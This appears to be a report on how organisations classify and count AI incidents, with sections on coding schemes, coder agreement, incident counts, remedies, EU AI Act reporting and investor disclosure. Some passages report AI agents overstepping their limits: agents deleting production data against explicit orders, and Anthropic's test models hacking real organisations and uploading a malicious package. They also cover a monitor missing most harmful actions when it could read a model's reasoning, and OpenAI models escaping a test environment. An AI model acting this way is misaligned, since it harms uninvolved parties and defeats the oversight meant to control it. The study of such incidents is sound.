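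Incidents labelled as both caused by AI and intentional are fairly common. Software labelled 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database. It attributed 699 to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to neither or to an unclear cause, and it labelled 416 as intentional. Only 289 incidents were not attributed to AI, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional ones must have been attributed to it.

The scheme records whether an outcome was intended but not who intended it, so the count of 127 does not mean that 127 AI systems had intentions. The database's own example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's. Many of the 127 may be fakes and scams in which the software produced harmful content that a person wanted. The companion scheme of risk domains has a label for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Of the 261 incidents in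 that part of the scheme, 253 are about systems that were not capable or robust enough, which leaves at most 8 for that label and three others combined.

The scheme also classifies intent by whether the outcome was expected, but it does not specify whose expectation counts, so an agent's action can be classified either way. Deleting the storage volume at PocketOS was the expected result of the agent's command, but Crane did not expect to lose the live customer data, and the agent may not have predicted that loss either.

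Hoffmann avoids this problem by attributing intentions only to people. When an agent breaks its instructions and nobody meant harm, the case is an AI failure. If someone approved the action without understanding it, the case is also a failure of human oversight.

Here is how the two schemes would probably classify the incidents:

| Incident | MIT causal scheme | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | AI; intentional or unintentional, depending on whose expectation counts | AI failure |
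| Amazon, as the Financial Times described it | AI; the same doubt about intent | AI failure |
| Amazon, as Amazon described it | Human; unintentional | Failure of human oversight, perhaps |
| PocketOS | AI; deleting the volume intentional, losing live data unintentional | AI failure |

Neither scheme has a label for bad permissions. Hoffmann's integration harm comes closest, but it applies to working systems, and it is hard to call an agent that while it is disobeying an order. Van der Meulen and colleagues count permissions among the risks that an organisation enacts through its own choices, not those embedded in the technology. On that view, the cause Amazon gives is real but lies within Amazon.

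### A boundary case from testing

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are probably the recent events that best justify speaking of intent in an AI system, if any do. They happened in cybersecurity tests, not in a workplace. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Its instructions said it was offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

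Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the four incidents in July. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September and now thinks the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on, and they were reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

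The best evidence came from rerunning the models from partway through the incidents with altered information. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about whether the internet was real, the hints should have made more difference.

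This resembles human recklessness more than malice. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to let METR, an outside evaluation group, investigate independently.

The test configuration and the models' conduct both mattered. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. But the configuration does not explain why models differ. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, but all three models faced the same kind of provocation.

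The MIT scheme could classify the tests as caused by AI and arising before deployment, with the usual doubt about intent. Hoffmann's chain of harm starts with deployment, so the tests strictly fall outside her scheme. The nearest label is AI failure, which would group a model that continued despite the evidence with a programming mistake in Arkansas's home-care formula. Engineers can correct a formula, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, though it thinks leaving out some of the alignment training probably contributed.

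A separate label for reckless conduct by an AI system would therefore be useful to developers, who can rerun and retrain a model, but much harder for deployers to apply. The agent's own explanation is the least reliable evidence, though the most tempting to use. Anthropic admits that it should not have relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". One of its monitoring systems made a similar mistake, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Lemkin's agent also explained why it had deleted his database, but there is no good reason to trust that explanation more than its statement that the data was gone for good.

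For most workplace incidents, "unintended failure" is still the best category, provided the record also shows what the agent had permission to do and which instruction it broke. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because causes often interact, as they also do when a single agent has an access token with broad permissions. Attributing intent to the agent in the PocketOS incident would add little, and it could give companies an excuse. Air Canada tried to disown what its chatbot had told a customer, and a company whose agent has deleted a client's records might similarly blame the agent.

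## How reliably can failures be classified, and how common is each kind?

An organisation can use a classification scheme only if people who read the same record usually choose the same category. If the insurance company's risk team calls an event deliberate misuse and its engineers call it an unintended failure, they will try to fix different things. Counts are also unreliable without agreement, because one coder might classify 40% of incidents as misuse when another would classify 25% that way.

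### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and label each one as misuse or unintended failure.

| | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: unintended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: misuse** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **First coder: unintended** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 reports. But they would also have agreed fairly often without reading any of them. If each had labelled 40% of the reports as misuse at random, both would have chosen misuse for 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4) and unintended failure for 36% (0.6 × 0.6), which makes 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond that:

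kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Researchers disagree about how high kappa should be. Some call anything above 0.6 substantial, while others want at least 0.8.

Percentage agreement is most misleading for rare categories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts organisations' responses to AI incidents into 32 subcategories, and two people labelled the same 300 records. They agreed on 97% of the records for "conflict of interest protections" because both rarely used the label. One used it three times and the other eight, but they chose the same record only once, so kappa was 0.17. They also agreed on 97% for "incident investigation", but kappa was 0.88 because both applied the label to 46 of the 56 records that either had chosen.

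### How well two models agreed on 9,001 incidents

In November 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues published labels for the 9,001 incidents they had assembled from the three public collections. They wrote the coding rules first and gave them to two language models. Claude Opus 5.5 read every incident's records and linked articles, and had to support each label with an exact quotation. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, independently coded a fixed 10% sample. The most important label is the risk type, which must be one of the 24 subdomains in the MIT domain scheme, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

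A human coder also labelled 100 incidents and agreed closely with the larger model, with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. The researchers compared the two models over three runs:

| Label | What the coder decides | Kappa between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type | Which of the 24 risks materialised | 0.88–0.90 |
| AI subject | Whether the harm fell on an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature | 0.76–0.83 |
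| Impact layer | Whether the harm first arose in the system's behaviour, in people's use of it or in society more widely | 0.73–0.80 |
| Provider | Who developed the system and offered it | 0.86–0.92 |
| Deployer | Who used the system under their own authority | 0.66–0.84 |

These figures are high, but a kappa of about 0.89 for risk type implies that the models disagreed on roughly one incident in ten. The researchers settled the disagreements by hand. The smaller model coded only about 900 incidents, so the other 8,100 or so did not get this second check.

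The deployer label had the lowest kappa in the table and varied most between runs. This makes failures in organisations harder to study, because the deployer is usually the organisation where the failure happened. A news article about a faulty hiring tool may name the software company but describe its customer only as "a large retailer".

High agreement between the two models does not prove that the labels are right. Anthropic makes both, and they followed the same instructions, so they may have made the same mistakes. The human check is better evidence, but only one person did it, and a single figure for all the labels could hide one that is unreliable.

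Under the coding rules, coders also record whether the harm arose within the provider's intended purpose or from misuse and, in cases of misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. An organisation would find this label especially useful, but the researchers' agreement figures do not cover it.

### Harm is easier to label than cause

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The researchers measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150 incidents, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the failure mode, where it fell below the conventional threshold of 0.80. The researchers therefore treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

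This difference is understandable when the evidence comes mainly from the press. A journalist can establish that a chatbot showed a child violent material, but may be unable to find out whether a filter broke or the company never built one. This limit may also help explain why Allmendinger and colleagues got such high agreement on risk type, since most of the 24 risks describe a kind of harm or hazard rather than a technical cause.

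People can also disagree about whether a text describes a risk at all. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, compared how several people and a language model judged whether passages from company documents acknowledged any AI risk. Kappa was 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of people and 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person.

The coders then labelled each passage with one or more of the 24 MIT risks. The researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder labels a passage "privacy" and "discrimination" and another labels it only "privacy", the similarity is 0.5. Average similarity ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 between two people, and from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person. Company documents are different from incident reports, but these coders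 used the same list of risks and their labels often overlapped by only about half.

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to label AIID reports for its *incident view*, and reports that the labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. That could be a modest standard if the experts agreed only as well as the people in *Unmitigated?* did.

Engineers have classified failures more reliably when using records of their own systems. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examines 156 failures in services that run AI models for customers, sorted by root cause into infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Two people tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where they had disagreed, then five engineers labelled the incidents. A second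 labelling of 31 incidents matched the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00.

These engineers had an easier job than someone classifying news reports, because their categories correspond to parts of a service they could inspect and don't require guessing what a person intended.

### Rules for close calls

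Many incidents fit more than one risk type. For these, Allmendinger and colleagues give the coder six rules to apply in order, of which the first four are the most relevant here:

1. **Who drove it.** If a person deliberately used AI to do harm, the incident belongs under malicious actors. If the system failed or misbehaved on its own, it belongs under misinformation or system failures.
2. **Target.** Harm aimed at specific victims is fraud or targeted manipulation. Harm aimed at a population or at public opinion is disinformation.
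3. **Data or system.** Exposure of personal data is a privacy risk. An attack on the AI system itself is a security risk, even if data leaked as a result.
4. **Information or action.** Wrong information that misled someone is "false or misleading information". A wrong action, such as a car crash, is "lack of capability or robustness".

The other two rules separate biased decisions from unequal accuracy, and sort fabricated political media. Here is how three familiar cases come out:

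| Case | Label under these rules | Labels under another scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Hoffmann: attack, and perhaps AI failure |
| Lawyers file invented precedents in *Mata v. Avianca* | False or misleading information | Li and colleagues: hallucination and improper use |
| Arkansas's algorithm miscalculates home-care hours | Lack of capability or robustness | Hoffmann: AI failure |

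The researchers chose the Instagram label themselves, and it follows from the third rule. But the hackers clearly meant harm, so a coder who applied the first rule literally would put the case under malicious actors and never reach the third. To get the researchers' answer, the coder has to assume that the first rule covers people who use AI as a tool, not people who attack an AI system. That reading is sensible, but the rule should state it. Huwyler would call the case misuse if the hackers manipulated the chatbot with their prompts, because his misuse category includes that technique.

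Assuming that nobody set out to do harm with ChatGPT in *Mata*, the first rule excludes malicious actors, and the fourth classifies the case as false information. That label omits the lawyers' role. The MIT list does include "overreliance and unsafe use", but none of the six rules specifies when a coder should prefer it. The improper-use label that Li and colleagues add is more useful to a law firm, because the firm can make its lawyers check their citations.

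The Arkansas case is the easiest of the three to classify, and it counts as a system that did its job badly under both schemes. But the algorithm mishandled particular conditions, such as cerebral palsy, so the fifth rule could make it a case of unequal performance across groups. The fourth rule comes before the fifth and seems to settle the question, though a lawyer preparing a discrimination claim might well prefer the unequal performance label.

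Rules like these can raise agreement without making the labels more informative. The fourth rule uses an agent deleting files as an example of lack of capability, so two coders would probably both give the Replit database deletion that label. But the agent broke an explicit order, so the MIT label for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes fits at least as well. Anyone searching the records for disobedient agents would miss the case if it were labelled as lack of capability.

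Recording several labels keeps this information but makes coding and counting harder. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIID hosts several schemes because its makers assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can design categories that never overlap but are still narrow enough to be informative.

### How often each kind appears

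Several researchers have counted the incidents in each category, with very different results. In the table, Hoffmann and Li and colleagues can each count an incident in more than one percentage because it can have several labels.

| Source | Incidents counted | Deliberate harm | Failures of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 chosen at random from the AIID | 48 (24%) that were either misuse or harm by design, plus the confirmed cases of each | AI failure: 89 (45%) |
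| Li and colleagues | 499 involving generative AI | Malicious use: 198 (40%) | Hallucination: 56 (11%) |
| AIID's automatic MIT labels | 988 | Malicious actors and misuse: 283 (29%) | System safety, failures and limitations: 261 (26%) |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all incidents | 9,001 | Malicious actors and misuse: 43% | System safety, failures and limitations: 13% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, matched incidents | 1,901 involving listed companies | Malicious actors and misuse: 8% | System safety, failures and limitations: 30% |
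| Huwyler | 133 from the AIID | "Misuse", broadly defined: 81 (61%) | Unreliable outputs: 36 (27%) |

Huwyler's figures are the least dependable. He ranks misuse first in his results section, but in his methods section he says unreliable outputs and biases are the most common failures, apparently in the same set of incidents. He also says in one place that the set covers 2019 to 2025 and in another that it covers May to November 2025.

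Innocent mistakes by users are much rarer in these counts than malice. Li and colleagues recorded only 23 cases of improper use, 5% of their total.

### Why the counts differ

Part of the difference comes from how broad the categories are. Hoffmann's category of AI failures includes biased and false output, much of which the MIT scheme puts under discrimination or misinformation. On the AI Incident Database's page of automatic labels, system safety, discrimination and misinformation together account for 589 incidents, or 60%. Hoffmann would not count some of these as AI failures, but her 45% is compatible with the page's 26% for system safety alone.

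Her figure comes from a random sample of 200, so the true share of AI failures in the AIID could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. The samples also come from different periods and collections. About two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from the OECD's automated news monitor, which neither Hoffmann nor Li and colleagues used.

The share of failures that are malicious depends on the type of system, because some are much easier to abuse than others. Li and colleagues looked only at generative AI, which excludes the Arkansas algorithm and Michigan's MIDAS. Far more people can make a fake photograph with an image generator than can commit a crime with a state's benefits software. Even within generative AI, malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, while hallucination was common among those that produce text, so a company that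 uses AI only to draft letters should not expect 40% of its failures to be malicious.

Allowing several labels per incident makes a fairly small difference overall. The figures that Li and colleagues give for each failure mode add up to 557 labels for 499 incidents, so if every incident got at least one label, at least 441 got only one. Small categories are more sensitive. If the coders had been forced to choose between hallucination and improper use for each false court filing, many of the 23 cases of improper use might have been classified as hallucination instead.

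The largest gap is within the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, where malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of all coded incidents but only 8% of matched ones. The researchers could match an incident only if it had a provider or deployer registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with filings from before and after the event. Of the 3,828 malicious incidents, 1,706 had no named provider or deployer. Many of the others presumably involved criminals or private companies.

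The published percentages imply that only about 150 of the 3,828 malicious incidents (4%) could be matched. About half of the system safety incidents could be. A crashed Tesla is easy to trace to a listed company, but whoever is behind a cloned voice on the telephone may never be identified.

Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of incidents in collections that depend on news and 8% of incidents involving listed companies, so neither figure is its true overall share. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents behind the 8% figure, and they have little in common with a hospital or a regional insurer.

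The shares also depend on what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode involving the same system and organisation as one incident, and count similar acts by different people separately. MIDAS's 20,000 wrongly flagged cases would be one incident, while 20 fraudsters who each faked a different celebrity would count as 20. The researchers also instruct the model to keep records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same event, so some incidents may appear twice. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures, and harm spread across many people, as an unsolved problem.

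### Why none of these figures is a failure rate

Suppose that in one year organisations suffer 1,000 deepfake frauds and 10,000 unintended failures. Suppose also that journalists report one in ten of the frauds, because they make good stories, and one in 200 of the failures. A collection of incidents based on news reports would then contain 100 frauds and 50 failures. Deliberate misuse would make up two-thirds of the collection but only about 9% of all incidents.

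Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but several researchers suspect that some kinds of failure are underreported. Hoffmann thinks integration harm may be underrepresented compared with misuse by people, which has driven much of the public debate. Li and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive, and often no duty, to publish the problems they find while developing and testing their products. Huwyler attributes his low counts of bias and drift to organisations not disclosing these failures. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the collections overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world.

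Expert opinion may not show how common each kind of failure is. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a ranking of risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of these risks with how often each appeared in a large set of incidents. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small differences in rank less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

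The experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth. Among the incidents, prompt injection was twelfth and misinformation was second. The experts may know about attacks that companies have kept quiet, or they may care more about how much damage an attack could do than how often it happens. They could also be overestimating prompt injection.

A company's own records have different gaps. The four root causes in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* suit engineers who need to keep a service running, but they include no obvious category for a biased decision or a customer who believed a wrong answer. Companies can also miss failures entirely. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that counted only automatic alerts would have missed all of these, and one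 that also counted human reports would still miss failures that went unreported.

Even if the public collections listed every failure, they would not be enough to calculate a failure rate, because they do not record how many systems are in use or how many decisions those systems make. Ten failures would be alarming among 100 hiring tools but might be tolerable among 100,000. For the same reason, a rise in incidents could mean that AI is becoming less reliable or simply that more organisations are using it.

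An organisation can measure some failure rates itself. The insurance company could have staff check 400 randomly chosen answers from its chatbot. If 12 were wrong, the error rate would be 3%, and the true figure would probably lie between about 2% and 5%. This would work for common errors but not for rare attacks. If criminals abused one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 400 would almost certainly miss the abuse.

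## What does the category change for the organisation?

An organisation that knows why its system failed can choose a measure that addresses the cause. Hoffmann points out, for example, that security practices can reduce misuse and attacks but not integration harm. Better testing can reduce AI failures, but it will not make up for weak human oversight.

Suppose flooded customers of the insurance company keep missing out on money they are due under their policies, and the chatbot plays a part each time. The complaints might look similar but have very different causes.

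| What went wrong | Category | What could help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee with a working login altered the policy documents that the chatbot reads | Deliberate misuse | Closing old accounts, limiting who can edit the documents, logging every change | A more accurate model |
| Brokers used the chatbot to advise shops, though its provider built it for household policies | Out-of-scope use | A written purpose, approval for new uses, a block on questions about business policies | Stronger passwords, because the brokers had permission to log in |
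| The chatbot guessed, and a call-centre worker repeated the guess as fact | Overstated output | Showing the policy clause beside each answer and giving staff time to read it | Limiting who can log in |
| The insurer reworded its policies in January, and the chatbot still used last year's text | Unintended failure | Testing the chatbot again after every change to the policies | A written purpose, because nobody went beyond it |
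| The chatbot answered correctly, but the insurer had closed its telephone line, and customers without power could not get online | Integration harm | An impact assessment before the line closed | More tests of the chatbot's answers |

### How good is the evidence for each measure?

Organisations can limit access to reduce deliberate misuse by insiders, but attacks from outside are harder to prevent. Engineers usually patch a weakness in ordinary software. Hoffmann explains that for an AI model, an effective patch may not exist or may make the model worse at its job, and that a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones. She therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will compromise some part of the system, and to avoid basing any essential decision on a single input. If Meta had required a second, independent proof of ownership before its support tool reset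 a password, the bug in its first check might not have let the attackers in.

Providers can also test how useful a model would be to a criminal. Hoffmann suggests asking whether the model can do the harmful task, how well it does it, and how much it adds to what the criminal could do without it. A fraudster can already write a passable scam email, so a provider might gain little by blocking such requests.

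For out-of-scope use, van der Meulen and colleagues recommend an inventory of every generative AI tool in the organisation. Each entry should list who may use the tool, for what purpose, where a person must review the output, and who is accountable. Investigators can then compare the actual use with the permitted purpose. Whether an inventory would prevent out-of-scope use is less clear. Almost half of the employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey admitted to breaking their employer's AI rules, and many of them would probably ignore an inventory too. Technical limits, such as making an assistant refuse to accept job applications, seem more likely to work.

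Verification has better experimental support. In the studies of overreliance, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when explanations made checking much easier. Some of the organisations that van der Meulen and colleagues studied also restrict who may use the tools. One executive described asking staff, "Do you have the expertise to challenge the output?" Anyone who did not was barred from using generative AI. The rule is sensible, but people with expertise do not always check. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, filed invented cases even though he was qualified to look them up.

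Outside testing of the Epic sepsis model revealed how many cases the first version missed, which shows the value of validation. But Hoffmann notes that developers have few agreed methods for showing that a system is accurate and reliable. She also thinks organisations are much less likely to pay for expensive checks, such as real-world tests before deployment or audits after it, unless the law requires them.

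To prevent integration harm, Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment before the organisation commits to a system. The assessors study the planned use and its setting, consult the people it will affect, and use what they learn to change the design or decide against deployment. They need to understand both the software and the workplace. At Starbucks, for example, a barista could have explained how a shift change at two days' notice affects a parent, which an engineer might not have realised.

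Of these measures, impact assessments have the weakest evidence. Hoffmann gives no case in which one prevented harm, and an assessment helps only if managers are willing to act on it. Starbucks could have learned about the hardship from an assessment and chosen the savings anyway.

### Sorting risks by who can manage them

The categories so far concern how a failure came about. Van der Meulen and colleagues at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) instead ask what the organisation can control. They interviewed executives at 41 organisations in the first half of 2025 and, from those interviews, distinguished two types of generative AI risk.

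*Embedded risks* are present in the technology before the organisation decides how to deploy it, while *enacted risks* come from the organisation's choices about how to configure and use it. Van der Meulen and colleagues illustrate both with a hiring manager who asks a model to draft a job description. The embedded risks are that the model may have learned biased language or outdated practices from old job adverts, and that the vendor may change it without much warning. The enacted risks are that the manager might paste confidential information into a public tool, or post the draft without reading it properly.

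An organisation cannot remove embedded risks, but it can choose its vendors carefully, commission independent evaluations and write contracts that require notice of changes. One executive had begun holding quarterly meetings with vendors about their plans. For enacted risks, an organisation needs internal rules and technical controls. For both types, van der Meulen and colleagues recommend logging prompts, outputs and human interventions, and naming someone to keep assessing the risk.

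The distinction is useful when a tool appears to have caused a problem that already existed. Many organisations connect a model to their own files so that it can answer questions from them. An employee who asks about typical salaries might then see what the executives earn. The employee already had permission to open the salary file but had never found it, so the model did not bypass any access controls. The organisation needs to correct its file permissions, because a better model would still find the salaries.

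Many failures involve both types of risk. If the model invents a qualification for the job and the manager posts it without checking, the invention comes from an embedded risk and the posting from an enacted one. Attacks also involve both, because the weakness may be in the model while the organisation is responsible for the safeguards. The scheme does not show how much each type contributed to a failure. The interviews did not test whether organisations that sort risks this way have fewer incidents.

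*Managing the risks of generative AI*, a paper in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, fits these risks into a scheme that banks already use. It reviews 76 peer-reviewed articles, using software to find which keywords tend to occur together. Five themes emerged:

- the enterprise readiness gap
- novice risk work
- shadow governance of generative AI
- unethical generative AI
- innovation drift

The paper links these themes to 10 types of risk and 36 specific risks, such as hallucination and loss of control. It then maps the results onto the four categories of operational risk in Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks should hold. Basel II attributes operational losses to failures of internal processes, people or systems, or to external events. An insurer could sort its own AI losses in the same way:

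| Basel II category | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Internal processes | Nobody tests the chatbot again after the policies change |
| People | A claims handler pastes medical records into a public chatbot |
| Systems | The model invents an exclusion that is not in the policy |
| External events | A fraudster clones an executive's voice and requests a payment |

A bank that uses these categories can record AI losses alongside its other losses and assign them to risk managers who already know the categories. But the categories do not separate malice from error. A clerk who sells customers' data and a clerk who leaks it by accident both fall under "people", although the bank would respond to them very differently.

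Basel II also excludes strategic risk from operational risk, while *Managing the risks of generative AI* concludes that the risks of generative AI are strategic as well as operational. The bank would therefore have to record some of these risks elsewhere. Because Basel II covers the bank's own losses, harm to other people counts only if it costs the bank money.

### The duty to report serious incidents

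Under the EU's AI Act, whether a company must report an incident depends mainly on the type of system and the harm. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the relevant rules, requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in draft guidance, covers incidents and malfunctions that lead to certain harms, directly or indirectly. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than these limits:

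| What happened | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

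The reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

Reporting duties under Article 73 are narrower in some sectors. If a medical device contains a high-risk AI system, its provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to some other providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives critical infrastructure as an example.

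It is not entirely clear whether Article 73 applies yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026. But the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties the EU has postponed.

The wording of the Act supports Digital Policy Alert. *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, applies the Act from 2 August 2026 and does not postpone Article 73. But it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until the first of these rules start in December 2027, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect.

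Providers also lack final guidance. The Commission was supposed to issue it by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written around the time of the July 2026 amendments, describes the final version as still unpublished.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidance does not cover this duty. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

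A deployer should therefore not rely on the law to decide which failures to record. The insurer's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, so even a long series of wrong answers about flood cover might never be reported to an authority under Article 73.

### What organisations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines how organisations, courts and others responded to the incidents in 9,705 entries from the three public collections. For each entry, a language model read one news article and listed the actions that followed the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles (29%). The researchers then classified the responses in 6,893 of the remaining entries. The ranges below show how results differ across the three collections, and an entry can appear in several rows.

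| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action, such as a lawsuit or an official order | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial or market measures, including compensation | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for staff, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

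The researchers began with an existing list of measures for reducing AI risk, compiled from published frameworks. The list covered what organisations should do to prevent harm, so it had no categories for legal action, compensation or denial. In each collection, at least three-quarters of the classified entries included a response that the researchers had to add to the list.

An organisation can contest an accusation and correct the problem at the same time. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and then resumed the service. It also said it believed it had complied with European privacy law.

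These figures are a poor guide to how organisations usually respond, because lawsuits make news while engineers may correct a model without telling anyone. The researchers used only the first article linked to each incident, which may have appeared before a settlement or a fix. They also did not check whether organisations kept their promises. A second model compared 375 extracted statements with the articles and rated 87% of the statements faithful.

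Above all, the figures do not show whether a response worked. If an insurer withdrew its chatbot after a fraudster cloned an executive's voice, the study would count that as a restriction, even though the fraud did not involve the chatbot.

### What listed companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, classifying both by the same 24 risk types. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's next periodic filing covered that type of risk or the company reported the incident itself.

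By this test, companies disclosed 67% of system failures, a group that includes errors and attacks on AI systems. They disclosed only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which damage the supply of information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Alphabet provides an example of each. It had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but none of its filings covered the type of harm that occurred when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

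A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance, 29% of social system harms would have matched a warning made before the incident, but only 1% did. Companies seem to leave these harms out of their warnings systematically.

This is likely because nobody can easily make the company pay for them. A person whose data leaks can complain or sue, but harm to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. Similarly, companies failed to disclose the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents, most of which involved someone misusing an AI system. If a scammer runs a deepfake advertisement on Facebook, the victim loses the money, and the law largely shields Meta from liability for what others post.

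Disclosure has improved for some harms. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 61% of system failures from 2016 to 2019, but in 19% from 2024 to 2026. For social system harms, the non-disclosure rate has stayed close to 100%.

Companies reported the incidents themselves in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Even the 67% probably overstates how much investors learn, because the test matches only the type of risk and so also counts vague warnings.

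Companies were also more likely to have disclosed the risk type in advance when they provided the system (58% of incidents) than when they only deployed it (24%). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can leave out risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing a model without notice.

An organisation that builds its internal list of risks from its investor filings will therefore tend to overlook harm to other people. It would probably list a chatbot error that leads to a lawsuit but omit a working system that makes life harder for people who cannot sue. An impact assessment is meant to find such harm, because the assessors ask the people affected.

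Disclosure can change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The evidence for AI is weaker. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in October 2023, but the researchers attribute this and similar changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure in financial filings.

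### Do the categories shift blame onto users?

A provider has an interest in which category a failure falls into. If the failure counts as out-of-scope use or overreliance, the deployer has to change its rules or train its staff. If it counts as an unintended failure of the product, the provider may have to repair the product and compensate people. The provider also writes the intended purpose, and could define it so narrowly that most failures count as out-of-scope use.

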